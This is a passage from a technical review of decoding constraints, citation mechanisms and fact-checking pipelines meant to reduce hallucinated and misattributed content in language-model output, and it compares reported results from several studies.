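The classifier needs training examples in which the text goes wrong at a known point. Choi and colleagues made some by pairing a response with an unrelated source. For others, they cut a response at a random point and had a model continue it from the wrong source, with more random sampling. Tokens before the first error are labeled 1, and the rest are labeled 0. These errors are cruder than misattribution, such as writing 4.2 instead of 3.6 when both figures are in the right document, so the classifier may be worse at catching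 it.

The tests used Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters. In conversations about a Wikipedia passage, KCTS raised an automatic score for agreement with the passage from 75.7 to 91.8, while a score for naturalness fell from 71.7 to 62.3. Steering only the first five tokens raised the agreement score to 85.9, which fits the idea that one early error leads to more. ChatGPT scored 96.2 without steering, so a better model helped more than the search.

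Three people, two of whom wrote the paper, also rated news summaries on a three-point scale. KCTS scored 2.97 for agreement with the article, slightly above ChatGPT's 2.93 and well above the unsteered model's 2.60. For completeness, it scored 2.40, above the unsteered model's 2.13 but far below ChatGPT's 2.88.

The method offers no guarantees because its classifier can be wrong. Choi and colleagues supplied the correct passage in every dialogue test, so their results don't include retrieval errors, and they warn that a false source will probably lead to false output. The method is also slow, since each token needs many rounds of search and each round runs both the language model and the classifier.

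### Scoring tokens by the model's internal signals

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, use a method called DESCAPE to steer generation without a source. It relies on earlier findings that language models recall facts largely in the MLP components of certain middle layers. Ryu and colleagues switched off the MLPs in one stretch of layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell most when they switched off the MLPs in layers 12 to 18.

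They then define a signal for each candidate token $v$:

$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{off}}(v)$$

The second term uses the probability with those components switched off, so a high value means the token depends heavily on them. Names and numbers had high values, while words like "the" had values near zero. Wrong tokens had extremely high values more often than correct ones. DESCAPE therefore treats moderate dependence as a good sign and extreme dependence as a warning.

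The program subtracts $0.5 \times (\delta - 3)$ from a token's log probability if its signal $\delta$ is above 3, and adds 0.3 if $\delta$ is between 0.5 and 3. Suppose the token 4.2 has a probability of 0.6 and a signal of 5, while the token 3.6 has a probability of 0.4 and a signal of 1. The penalty multiplies the weight of 4.2 by 0.37, giving 0.22, and the bonus multiplies the weight of 3.6 by 1.35, giving 0.54, so 3.6 becomes the more likely token. A small added network estimates the signal so that the model doesn't have to run twice, and generation took only 1.1 times as long as normal.

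The results are mixed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, the share of Llama's answers that were both true and informative rose from 44.4 to 48.5 percent. But the share of true answers fell slightly, from 62.9 to 62.0 percent, so the gain came from more informative answers. The share of true answers rose by 1.3 percentage points for Mistral and 1.4 for Qwen2.5. In biographies, the share of claims that known sources supported rose from 47.1 to 67.2 percent for Llama but by less than one point for the other two models.

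On short factual questions, Llama's exact-match score fell from 10.1 to 1.8 percent. Ryu and colleagues attribute much of the weak performance on these questions to longer answers, which strict matching counts as wrong.

It is too early to rely on the signal, because the gains are uneven and were measured on only three small models. The method can penalize correct tokens, and it doesn't distinguish a model that never learned a fact from one that learned it but is about to write something else. At best, it helps a model use what it learned in training. It can't check whether 3.6 is the figure in the annual report, because it has no access to the report.

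### Masks built from a database of facts

A knowledge base stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Danny Boyle, date of birth, 20 October 1956". Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues (2025), in *ReFactX*, turned more than 800 million triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, into short texts. They stored these as a prefix tree, in which facts that begin with the same tokens share a branch. The tree then serves as a mask. For the question "When was the director of Slumdog Millionaire born?", the process works like this:

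1. The model plans its answer in ordinary text and writes the command "Fact:".
2. The command switches on the mask, which allows only tokens that continue a stored fact. The model writes that the director of Slumdog Millionaire is Danny Boyle.
3. At the end of the fact the mask switches off, and the model can reason freely or ask for another fact.
4. The model asks for a fact about Danny Boyle. Without the mask it would have written "born" and a wrong date. The mask blocks "born", because the stored relation has the name "date of birth", and once the model has written that relation, it can only finish with the stored date.
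5. The mask switches off again and the model writes its answer.

The database takes up 95 gigabytes and adds about 1 percent to generation time. The program also blocks facts the model has already written, because models repeated them in early tests.

The mask guarantees that every fact written after the command exists in the knowledge base, but not that the fact is relevant. The model picks the subject, the relation and, if there are several, the object. For example, the tree holds 26 countries for the euro, and the mask allows them all. The final answer is free text, so the model can also draw a wrong conclusion from the right facts.

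Pozzi and colleagues tested four models on samples of 200 questions from each of three public datasets. They added 278 questions about matters such as company ownership from a central bank's private database, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. For comparison, the same models received the same instructions without the mask and had to write the facts from memory. One of the four, Llama-3.3-70B, judged all the answers, including its own. Its precision and accuracy figures imply the following results:

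| Questions | Source of the facts | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Memory | 56.5% | 35.5% | 8.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | ReFactX | 81.0% | 5.5% | 13.5% |
| Mintaka | Memory | 82.0% | 16.0% | 2.0% |
| Mintaka | ReFactX | 56.0% | 5.0% | 39.0% |
| WebQSP | Memory | 80.5% | 17.5% | 2.0% |
| WebQSP | ReFactX | 63.5% | 11.0% | 25.5% |
| Central bank | Memory | 18.3% | 61.2% | 20.5% |
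| Central bank | ReFactX | 42.8% | 42.8% | 14.4% |

Wrong answers became rarer in all four tests, but so did right answers on Mintaka and WebQSP. The model had instructions to say "I don't know" when it found no supporting fact, and it often gave no answer when it could have answered correctly from memory. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

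The central bank's questions are the best test of what the mask adds, because the models' memory was of little use in answering them. Correct answers more than doubled, but half of the answers given were still wrong, even though every fact behind them came from the database. The two largest models got fewer than 10 percent of the counting questions right. To count a company's subsidiaries, for instance, the model would have to write out each one and recognise when the list was complete. The model also writes from left to right, so the facts have to lead from the information in the question to the answer.

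The database may be out of date or incomplete. ReFactX used a copy of Wikidata from 11 December 2024. While the mask is on, a model can't write a later fact even if it learned one in training. The copy also left out qualifiers, notes attached to a fact such as the year a figure applies to. A company's revenue could appear as 4.2 million euros with no year. A model asked about 2023 could write this fact under the mask and make the same mistake as in the original record.

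### Stored facts and wrong answers

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had already used a mask to restrict a model to whole chains of stored facts. Its program collects every chain of up to two facts that starts from a person or thing in the question. A small model trained for the task writes ten of these chains under a mask and proposes an answer after each. A general model such as GPT-4o-mini then reads the chains and proposed answers and writes the final answer without a mask.

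They call the result "zero hallucination", meaning that every chain exists in the knowledge base. They measured this only for correct answers, and it was true for all of them. When they removed the mask on a set of complex questions, only 48.1 percent of the correct answers came with a real chain, but the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. On the simpler WebQSP questions, removing the mask lowered both figures.

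Choosing the right chain mattered far more. The system found at least one right answer to 92.7 percent of the WebQSP questions when a trained Llama-3.1-8B wrote the chains, but only 28.3 percent when the same model wrote them untrained, under the same kind of mask. ChatGPT, which wrote the final answers in both cases, scored 59.3 percent without a knowledge base, so giving it irrelevant stored facts seems to have been worse than giving it none.

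Luo and colleagues describe two failures. When asked which electorate the politician Anna Bligh represented, the system wrote a chain about the government office she held and answered "Queensland" instead of South Brisbane. When asked who plays Ken Barlow in the television series Coronation Street, it answered "Ken Barlow" because the knowledge base didn't contain the actor's name.

A chain can also be correct and relevant but still not prove the answer. In the paper's introductory example, Alice is married to Bob and Bob is Charlie's father. One could infer that Alice is Charlie's mother, but she could also be his stepmother.

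In another example, run without the mask, the model incorrectly wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he was from Mobile, Alabama. Memory helped here, but the mask covers only the chain, so a model that had memorized a false fact could contradict a correct chain in the same way.

Studies of other systems that search knowledge bases give some idea of how common such failures are, although these systems do not necessarily mask tokens. *Foresight-over-Graph* (2026) sorted the failures of earlier methods by hand and found that most began when the system chose the wrong relation or entity early in the search, after which the right evidence was hard to reach. *KGVoyager* (2026) examined 156 cases in which a system got nothing right in three attempts. Of these, 31 percent were reasoning errors, such as picking the wrong entity or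 leaving out a condition. Another 36 percent were problems with writing or running the database query, and in nearly all of these the system stopped too early.

A mask wouldn't prevent a wrong choice of entity, because the wrong entity is in the database too. But some of the recorded failures aren't factual errors. In 18 percent of the *KGVoyager* cases, the content matched the reference answer but the form differed, such as when the system returned the identifiers of research papers instead of their titles. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) examined 50 failures of its own method, and the largest group had sound reasoning but a wrong final answer, probably in part because the answer and the reference used different names for the same thing.

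### Truth-Aware Decoding and its oracle

ReFactX can look up each token because its facts have a fixed form. In *Truth-Aware Decoding*, Alpay and Alakkad (2025) set out a theory for ordinary text. They assume an oracle, a procedure that uses a knowledge base to mark each candidate next token as safe or unsafe, given the text so far. At each step, the program discards the unsafe tokens and writes the most probable safe one.

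The theory depends on two properties of the oracle. It is sound if every token it accepts keeps the text consistent with the knowledge base. It is complete if it accepts every token that continues a truthful text. From these properties, Alpay and Alakkad derive three results:

- If the oracle is sound, the whole output is consistent with the knowledge base. The empty text is consistent, and each new token preserves consistency.
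- Suppose the oracle is both sound and complete, and compare the output with any truthful text. Up to and including the first token where they differ, the output is at least as probable as the truthful text. The oracle accepted both tokens at that point, and the program took the more probable one.
- If the oracle is incomplete, there is some truthful text that the program can't write.

These guarantees are narrower than the name of the method suggests. The method checks answers for consistency with a knowledge base, so it would accept a false answer if the base contained the misprinted revenue figure. The comparison of probabilities covers the text only up to the first difference. None of the results requires the output to answer the question.

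The larger difficulty is that the proofs assume an oracle that can judge unfinished sentences, and almost any beginning can still lead to a true sentence. "Revenue in 2023 was 4.2" could continue "million euros in an early draft, but the final figure was 3.6". A complete oracle, meaning one that never rules out a true sentence, would have to accept 4.2 and then steer the rest of the sentence towards a true ending. Rejecting 4.2 immediately would prevent the mistake but also rule out true sentences. Nobody has a complete oracle for open-ended text, and such an oracle would need to contain most of the information the model is there to provide.

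The paper also includes a worked example in which the method raises accuracy from 72 to 89 percent on 1,000 questions, but the numbers are assumed, so they are not evidence that the method works. Alpay and Alakkad also calculate that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 40 microseconds per check, the checks for 128 tokens of text would take 256 seconds. They estimate that ruling out most tokens in advance and checking the rest in batches would reduce this to 7.7 seconds.

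A more practical idea in the paper is to set a minimum for the retained mass. If the mass drops below it, the program searches for more documents and updates the oracle, and if that doesn't help, it declines to answer. With an ordinary mask, generation would continue even if the model had put nearly all its probability on something the mask forbids.

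## Constraints on citations and quotations

Citations are easier to constrain than ordinary text, for which nobody has an oracle that can judge half-written sentences. A program can determine exactly whether a document is in a collection and whether a series of words occurs in it. A mask can therefore guarantee that a cited document exists or that a quotation is verbatim, but not that the document supports the claim.

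### Identifiers from a closed list

Suppose the company's collection contains two documents, "annual-report-2023" and "annual-report-2024". A schema can make these the only permitted values of the document field. Once the model has written "annual-report-202", the mask allows only a 3 or a 4. The model therefore can't invent a report for 2022, but it can still choose the wrong report.

Without such a list, models often invent sources. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55.4 percent of the responses, the title matched no paper in four large indexes. The rate was 35.3 percent for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2 percent, partly because it declined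 to answer about half the time. When it did give a reference, the reference was invented 21.3 percent of the time.

References to real papers also contained errors. Of the references that identified a real paper, 97.1 percent named the right journal, but only 51.7 percent of those that named individual authors listed them correctly. When the list was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and made up the rest. Other references paired a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper, such as a cardiovascular study with an orthodontics paper's identifier.

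A constraint with a separate list for each field would not prevent that last error, because the title and the identifier both exist. It is safer to have the model write only the identifier and have the software copy the title, authors and date from the database. Topaz and colleagues recommend something similar.

Web access doesn't remove the problem either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3 to 13 percent of cited web addresses were fabricated. (Deep research agents are programs that search the web and write reports.) *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that some newer open-weight models cite far more than their predecessors when they have no internet access, so users see more invented references per answer. It conjectures that training with search tools taught the models to cite, and that they keep doing so without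 the tools. If so, a pipeline that turns off search should probably also tell the model not to cite.

A designer can also build the closed list into the model. In *C2-Cite* (2026), Yu, Bai and colleagues give each citation marker a numerical representation averaged from the words of its document. When the model is about to cite, it chooses among the supplied documents by comparing its internal state with these averages. Citation quality on a standard benchmark was 5.8 percent higher on average than with the best earlier method. The model still chooses by similarity of content, so it can pick the wrong document. Two annual reports from the same company, for example, would have very similar averages.

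### Date limits in the prompt

A pipeline can also state a rule in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models 144 questions under five sets of instructions, one of which limited the references to a range of years. They then looked up all 17,443 resulting references in two scholarly databases.

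| Model | Real references, no date limit | Real references, date limit | References outside the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.6% |

The models' references almost always met the date limit, but far fewer were real. A model can meet the limit by writing a permitted year, even if it has no real paper from that year to cite. Some models also padded their lists with invented references to reach a minimum length.

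The shares of real references are probably somewhat too low. The program scored each reference by its similarity to the closest database record, with 60 percent of the weight on the title, and counted it as real if it scored 0.85 or above. It labelled references between 0.60 and 0.85 "unresolved", and these made up 36 to 61 percent of the total in almost every test. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were invented, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. Applying those proportions to Claude Sonnet raises its share of real references to about 43 percent without the date limit and 18 percent with it, which is still a large drop.

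The choice of dates probably explains part of the drop. All the ranges ended in 2025 and their median length was five years, so the limit steered the models towards papers they were least likely to know from training. But Claude Sonnet's share of real references rose to 47.5 percent when the prompt asked for a survey with eight references.

These models are older and had no retrieval, so the percentages are a poor guide to current pipelines. A pipeline with retrieval could apply the date limit to the search and allow the model to cite only the documents found. This would strictly enforce the date limit and ensure that the references exist. If the search found nothing, the model would need a permitted output for that case, just as a schema needs an empty value.

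### Quotations copied token by token

A mask for quotations works like the one for stored facts, except that the prefix tree holds the sentences of the source. Suppose the annual report also contains the sentence "Revenue was flat in the first quarter." After the model writes "Revenue was", the mask allows only "4.2" and "flat". If the model picks "4.2", only one path remains, so the model has to copy the rest of that sentence.

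GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter system, already used a mask to enforce such a constraint in 2022. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it to write a claim, then a document title, then a quotation. After the first round of training, the model quoted accurately about 75 percent of the time without the mask. The mask removes the remaining misquotations.

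Human raters then judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to verify it. GopherCite met both standards on 80 percent of factual questions and 67 percent of questions that asked for an explanation. The other answers failed at least one standard despite including a verbatim quotation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions for which its confidence was lowest, the rates rose to 90 and 80 percent.

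GopherCite writes a claim first, then finds a quotation to fit it. ReClaim, from *Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reverses the order by alternating between two trained copies of Llama3-8B. The first copy is given the question and the passages, and a mask restricts it to copying sentences from the passages. The second writes a claim and is given only those sentences and the earlier output.

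The mask raised the share of verbatim quotations from about 75 to 100 percent, but how often the quotations supported the claims depended on the training. A version that used one trained model for both jobs also quoted perfectly, but its quotations supported only 69 percent of its sentences, compared with 91 percent for the version with two models. Llama3-8B, with three examples in its prompt but no special training or mask, reached 79 percent. These averages over three datasets show that a system can quote more accurately and still support its claims less often.

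The 91 percent may be too high, because Xia and colleagues had selected their training data with the same automatic entailment model that judged support. The system may have learned to produce text that this model scores as supported. The passages for two of the three datasets were also already known to be useful.

Answers can also be well supported but leave out what the question asks for. In one variant, an untrained model summarised each quotation, and support rose to between 94 and 98 percent. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, these answers contained only 33 percent of the expected facts, compared with 53.5 percent for the full system. A claim that restates its quotation is nearly always supported, even if the quotation is irrelevant. For example, a system asked about revenue in 2023 could write "Revenue was 4.2 million euros in 2024", which is supported but doesn't answer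 the question.

ReClaim's use of whole sentences has an advantage here. The quotation in the original revenue record is only "Revenue was 4.2 million euros in 2024", without the rest of the sentence. If the model had to copy all of it, the quotation would include "up from 3.6 million in 2023", and a reader would see the right figure next to the wrong one. But quoting whole sentences also makes the output longer, and ReClaim's is often more than twice as long as the answer alone.

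### The FullCite automaton

FullCite constrains the identifier and the quotation together. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, use an automaton with states for the claim, the document and the snippet, which is the quoted passage. Applied to the revenue question, it could run like this:

1. In the claim state, the model writes ordinary text, such as "Revenue in 2023 was 4.2 million euros".
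2. In the document state, it has to name one of the supplied documents. It picks "annual-report-2024".
3. In the snippet state, it can only copy from that document, and the snippet must be 20 to 512 characters long. It writes "Revenue was 4.2 million euros in 2024", which has 37 characters.
4. The automaton closes the citation and the model starts its next claim.

Every step follows the rules, and the result is the same misattribution as in the original record.

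If the model breaks a rule, the program discards the answer and starts again, up to three times. The temperature starts at 0.7 and rises by 0.5 with each retry. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to choose less probable tokens, which may help it find an answer that follows the rules but also makes its claims more random. If every attempt fails, the program returns "Cannot answer using provided documents."

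FullCite seems to work partly as a checker that runs during generation. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes "culturally responsive" where the source has "culturally responsible", and the constrained version would reject the output at that word and start again. A pure mask would rarely need such retries, because it would block a wrong word before the model wrote it.

Another version lets the model write the citation freely and corrects the snippet afterwards. The program finds the most similar passage in the named document, measuring similarity as the number of distinct words the two share divided by the number of distinct words across them. It accepts a match at 0.7 or above. If the model misquoted the report as "Revenue was 4.2 million euros in 2023", that text and the real one would share six of eight distinct words, a similarity of 0.75, so the program would restore "2024".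 The correction makes the quotation accurate and lets a careful reader see that it contradicts the claim, but it also removes the misquotation, which was a warning that the claim might be wrong.

Yeginbergen and colleagues tested two open-weight models on ASQA, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions from 32 fields in ExpertQA. Snippet-F1 measures how well the quoted passages match the correct evidence, and a perfect score is 100.

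| Questions | Model | Prompt only | Constrained | Aligned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Qwen3-8B | 12.80 | 55.11 | 61.87 |
| ASQA | Gemma-3-12B | 12.42 | 29.99 | 41.80 |
| BioASQ | Qwen3-8B | 6.18 | 17.35 | 24.23 |
| BioASQ | Gemma-3-12B | 28.84 | 20.76 | 20.90 |
| ExpertQA | Qwen3-8B | 5.56 | 27.23 | 28.44 |
| ExpertQA | Gemma-3-12B | 16.01 | 27.34 | 30.13 |

The constraint helped in five of the six cases, and correcting the snippet afterwards did better than the constraint in all six, sometimes only slightly. On BioASQ and ExpertQA, the scores stayed at 30 or below even when the quotations were genuine, so the models mostly quoted the wrong passages or too few of the right ones. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, extracted the evidence counted as correct for ASQA and ExpertQA, and the researchers reviewed it by hand.

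The gains on ASQA came with many refusals. All attempts failed on 56.6 percent of the questions under the constraint and on 41.7 percent with alignment, while the prompted models refused 0.2 percent. If the scores leave out refused questions, part of the improvement comes from dropping the hardest ones. Some refusals were probably right, because a document can be on the topic without containing the answer. For example, the document for an ASQA question about where *Three Billboards Outside Ebbing, Missouri* was filmed describes the film but not the location. The researchers removed the cases like this that they found, but they suspect others remained. The refusal rate was 5 percent or less on BioASQ and about 18 percent on ExpertQA.

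The constraint also did not change which documents the models cited most. Each BioASQ question came with five documents, and the first two received 81.8 percent of the citations in the prompted runs and 83.9 percent under the constraint. An even spread would give them 40 percent, but the mask accepts all five identifiers, so it does not even out the citations.

The constraint made models cite when they otherwise wouldn't. On yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, the citation rate rose from 35.6 to 90.4 percent, but the score for the answers fell from 81.8 to 63.9. Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute the higher score to missing citations, which is not entirely convincing, since a correct "yes" is still correct without one. However, answers from a run with no citations at all scored only 38.6, so these figures may not reliably measure how much the constraint harms the answers.

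They also measured how similar each claim was to its quotation, using a model that compares the meanings of sentences. They advise caution because the language model writes the claim and the citation together, which probably makes the two more alike whether or not the citation supports the claim. In the revenue example, "Revenue in 2023 was 4.2 million euros" and "Revenue was 4.2 million euros in 2024" would probably score as very similar, although the second doesn't support the first. GPT-5.4's ratings for support were also high on average, but in the human check, two of the researchers rated only 50 examples.

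### Citing during or after writing

The highest Snippet-F1 on ASQA in Yeginbergen and colleagues' tests, 75.07, came from a simpler method that wrote the whole answer first and then searched the documents for matching sentences. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches more broadly. A model that cites while writing chooses each source before the rest of the answer is written. A second pass can compare the finished answer with all the evidence, but it may also search for sources to support a mistaken claim.

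The two main measures are citation correctness and coverage. Citation correctness combines the share of the model's citations that are right with the share of right citations that the model found. Coverage is the share of expected citations that appear in the response. ALCE contains questions to be answered with citations, while FEVER contains single claims to verify.

| Questions | Method | Citing | Correctness | Coverage |
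|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Plain retrieval | During | 31.9% | 34.0% |
| ALCE | Plain retrieval | After | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| ALCE | Advanced | During | 20.5% | 37.2% |
| ALCE | Advanced | After | 42.2% | 74.8% |
| FEVER | Plain retrieval | During | 76.9% | 70.2% |
| FEVER | Plain retrieval | After | 67.1% | 75.4% |
| FEVER | Advanced | During | 93.7% | 27.2% |
| FEVER | Advanced | After | 76.6% | 74.4% |

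Citing after writing gave higher coverage than citing during writing in every pair. On FEVER, citing during writing gave more correct citations, and its advanced version made no wrong citations but had very low coverage. The plain retrieval methods are a fairer comparison than the advanced ones, because the advanced methods differ in more than timing. One reasons step by step before citing, and the other repeatedly retrieves and verifies evidence. The plain retrieval methods differ modestly in correctness.

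Some of the numbers are hard to explain. On ALCE, adding citations after generation without retrieval scored 88.1 percent for correctness, more than double the score of any method with retrieval, yet Saxena and colleagues conclude that retrieval matters most. On FEVER, the advanced method that cites during generation found 88.1 percent of the right citations but had 27.2 percent coverage, although the two measures are defined almost identically.

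In the human evaluation, two annotators from a university library examined 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset. The sources supported every claim in 78 percent of answers with citations added after generation and 69 percent of those with citations written during generation. The rates of invented or out-of-collection citations were 37 and 41 percent, respectively. A closed list of identifiers would prevent most of these citations with either method, and would probably matter more than when the citations are added.

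Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing in high-stakes work and citing during writing where precision matters most. That seems a reasonable starting point, but the study used Llama-3.1-8B for all but one of the methods, and a stronger model may be better at writing and citing together. The study also compares prompts and training rather than masks, so it doesn't show whether a hard constraint during writing works better than correction afterwards. FullCite gives more direct evidence for correction, also from small models.

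### Anthropic's citation feature

Anthropic's commercial feature splits the supplied documents into sentences before the model reads them. According to Anthropic's current guide, the model then marks its citations in a standard format, and the software converts each mark into the quoted text and its position. Since the software copies the quotation, the model cannot misquote it. This is also cheaper than having the model copy each passage, because the customer doesn't pay for the quoted text as output.

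Anthropic also promises valid pointers in a separate tutorial. Its current guide describes the feature as returning "the exact passages that support each claim", but the mechanism does not ensure that a cited passage supports the claim. In its own evaluations, Anthropic found the feature "significantly more likely" than a prompt alone to cite the most relevant quotations, but a higher frequency does not guarantee that any given citation is relevant.

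Anthropic's citations feature doesn't combine easily with a schema. An earlier version of the guide warned that requesting both citations and structured outputs would return an error, because citations have to appear between pieces of text and strict JSON leaves no room for them. The current guide recommends asking for one cited line per field, then converting the lines to a record. It warns that a prompt asking for only JSON may produce few or no citations. It also tells developers to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because Anthropic guarantees neither.

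### Real citations that don't support the claim

A closed list of valid addresses would not catch citations to pages that exist but don't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a 2025 benchmark in which the share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. The other 6 to 22 percent included citations to existing pages that didn't support the claim.

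Such errors can be hard to catch even when someone looks for them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) had language models check citations in legal texts, including some that named the right case but the wrong page. The models tended to accept a page because it was on the same topic, and sometimes invented a reason why it supported the claim. Prompting them to examine the specific page raised the catch rate on hard examples by 10 to 28 percentage points in one dataset and by 6 to 36 in another. Easy examples left little room for improvement because most models already caught over 95 percent of them.

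A quotation can also support a false claim. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) give an example in *GopherCite*, a post about their system. Asked "what does drinking red bull give you?", the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The quotation was genuine, and the raters marked the answer as plausible and supported but not true.

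## Checking finished text against evidence

Constraints on citations and quotations don't compare the source with the claim. A checker does that once the model has finished writing, usually in four steps:

1. It splits the text into claims.
2. It finds evidence for each claim, either in the documents that came with the task or by searching.
3. It judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. It keeps the claim, repairs it or flags it for a person.

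Each step can fail on its own, so a checker with an excellent judge can still pass a bad claim or reject a good one.

### Splitting text into claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets three requirements for splitting text into claims. The text must entail each claim, the claims together must cover everything verifiable in the text, and each claim must keep any context that affects its verdict.

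Splitting text into separate claims can easily remove context. In one example, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. A splitter might shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search could then find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker would reject a correct sentence. Losing context can also hide an error. Suppose the text says "Revenue in 2023 was 4.2 million euros", but the annual report gives that figure for a different year. If the splitter dropped "in 2023", the report would support the shorter claim and the checker would miss the error.

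A checker sometimes reaches the right verdict using evidence about the wrong person. For example, a program that splits text into claims might reduce a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies to "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a building architect named John Miller supports that claim.

To test whether a claim has lost important context, Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version with as much context as possible. They search for evidence for each version separately and compare the verdicts. Missing context counts as a problem only if adding it changes the verdict.

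Claimify, a program that splits text into separate claims, also looks for ambiguity. For example, a sentence might credit AI with advances in "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean both advances at both companies, or one at each. If the surrounding text doesn't settle which, Claimify skips the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. That avoids checking a claim the writer never made, but a pipeline should probably flag the sentence as unchecked.

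Researchers disagree about how finely to split claims. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that aggressive splitting can strip context. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which the judge accepts an unsplit claim on evidence for only some of its parts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) hypothesizes that splitting helps only if each part gets its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable, which might explain the conflicting results. Small error rates add up across parts. If a supported claim has four parts and the checker accepts each with an independent probability of 0.95, it accepts the whole claim only 81 percent of the time.

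### Finding the evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated errors of search from errors of judgment. They had the same judge, a model with 9 billion parameters, check 293 claims against two kinds of evidence collection. The small collections contained only evidence that human annotators had selected. The full ones contained 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the two FEVER datasets, and archived web pages for AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims. The judge could label a claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough information, or having conflicting evidence.

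| Claims | Accuracy, small collection | Accuracy, full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% |

On Wikipedia, nearly all the loss came from 65 claims for which the correct answer was "not enough information", rather than from the search missing evidence. The checker got 49 of these right with the small collections and only 14 with the full one. Of the 128 claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, it got 101 right with either collection. For many of the 65 claims, the small collections contained nothing on the subject, so abstaining was easy. The full collection supplied pages about the right subject, and the judge usually gave a definite verdict. Some of those verdicts may be correct, if Wikipedia contains evidence the annotators overlooked.

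On AVeriTeC, the search probably did matter. There were 99 claims, and the full collection contained all the cited pages for only 39 of them. The search returned all the cited pages for only six. However, the small collections held the annotators' own answers, which are easier to interpret than web pages, so the two conditions differ in more than the search.

Letting the model search repeatedly did not recover the loss on any of the three datasets, even when it made about ten times as many model calls.

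### Judging support

The judge can be an entailment model, a general language model or a fixed rule. An entailment model is a classifier that takes a document and a claim and returns the probability that the document entails the claim. A general language model receives both texts in a prompt with a question about them. A fixed rule might compare the numbers in the claim with those in the document. A rule always gives the same answer for the same input, but it can test only what someone can specify exactly.

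An old entailment model can be inaccurate. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims by hand and compared their labels with those from GPT-4o and a 2020 entailment model. GPT-4o's labels differed from theirs on five claims, and the entailment model's differed on 12 or 32, depending on how they set it up.

In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model as a judge and sorted its errors. On general text, its most common error was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document. Such a judge would accept the claim that revenue in 2023 was 4.2, since the report contains "revenue", "2023" and "4.2". On scientific claims, the same model was more often too strict, rejecting claims that the source didn't state in full.

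A checker can also be too strict because it fails to reason. Rao and Callison-Burch gave a specialised checker with 7 billion parameters the claim that water boils at 100°C and a document that gives the boiling point as 212°F. The checker rejected the claim, although the two temperatures are equal. Their own model accepted it after converting the units, but its written reasoning first equated 100°C with 100°F.

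The judge in Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment was often too strict. With the small collections, the checker gave wrong answers on 62 claims for which evidence existed, and in 56 of these cases the judge had all the evidence. For example, it did not accept a passage calling a film science fiction as evidence that the film wasn't horror. This was defensible, since a film can be both. The judge was less reasonable on several AVeriTeC claims, where it treated evidence that the story came from a satirical or fake news site as revealing nothing about the event itself.

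Other models were no better in this respect. Given the same evidence, ten judge models abstained on 8 to 38 percent of claims that annotators considered settled, and larger models did not consistently abstain less. The researchers didn't check whether the evidence in this test was complete, so some abstentions may have been correct.

### Acting on the verdict

Many pipelines apply further rules before they act on a verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a check of the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence that contradicts the claim, and the judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim. This prevented the checker from approving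 a false claim, but the final answer was still wrong. In all five cases of this kind, recomputing the verdict from the judge's assessment of each passage would have given the right answer.

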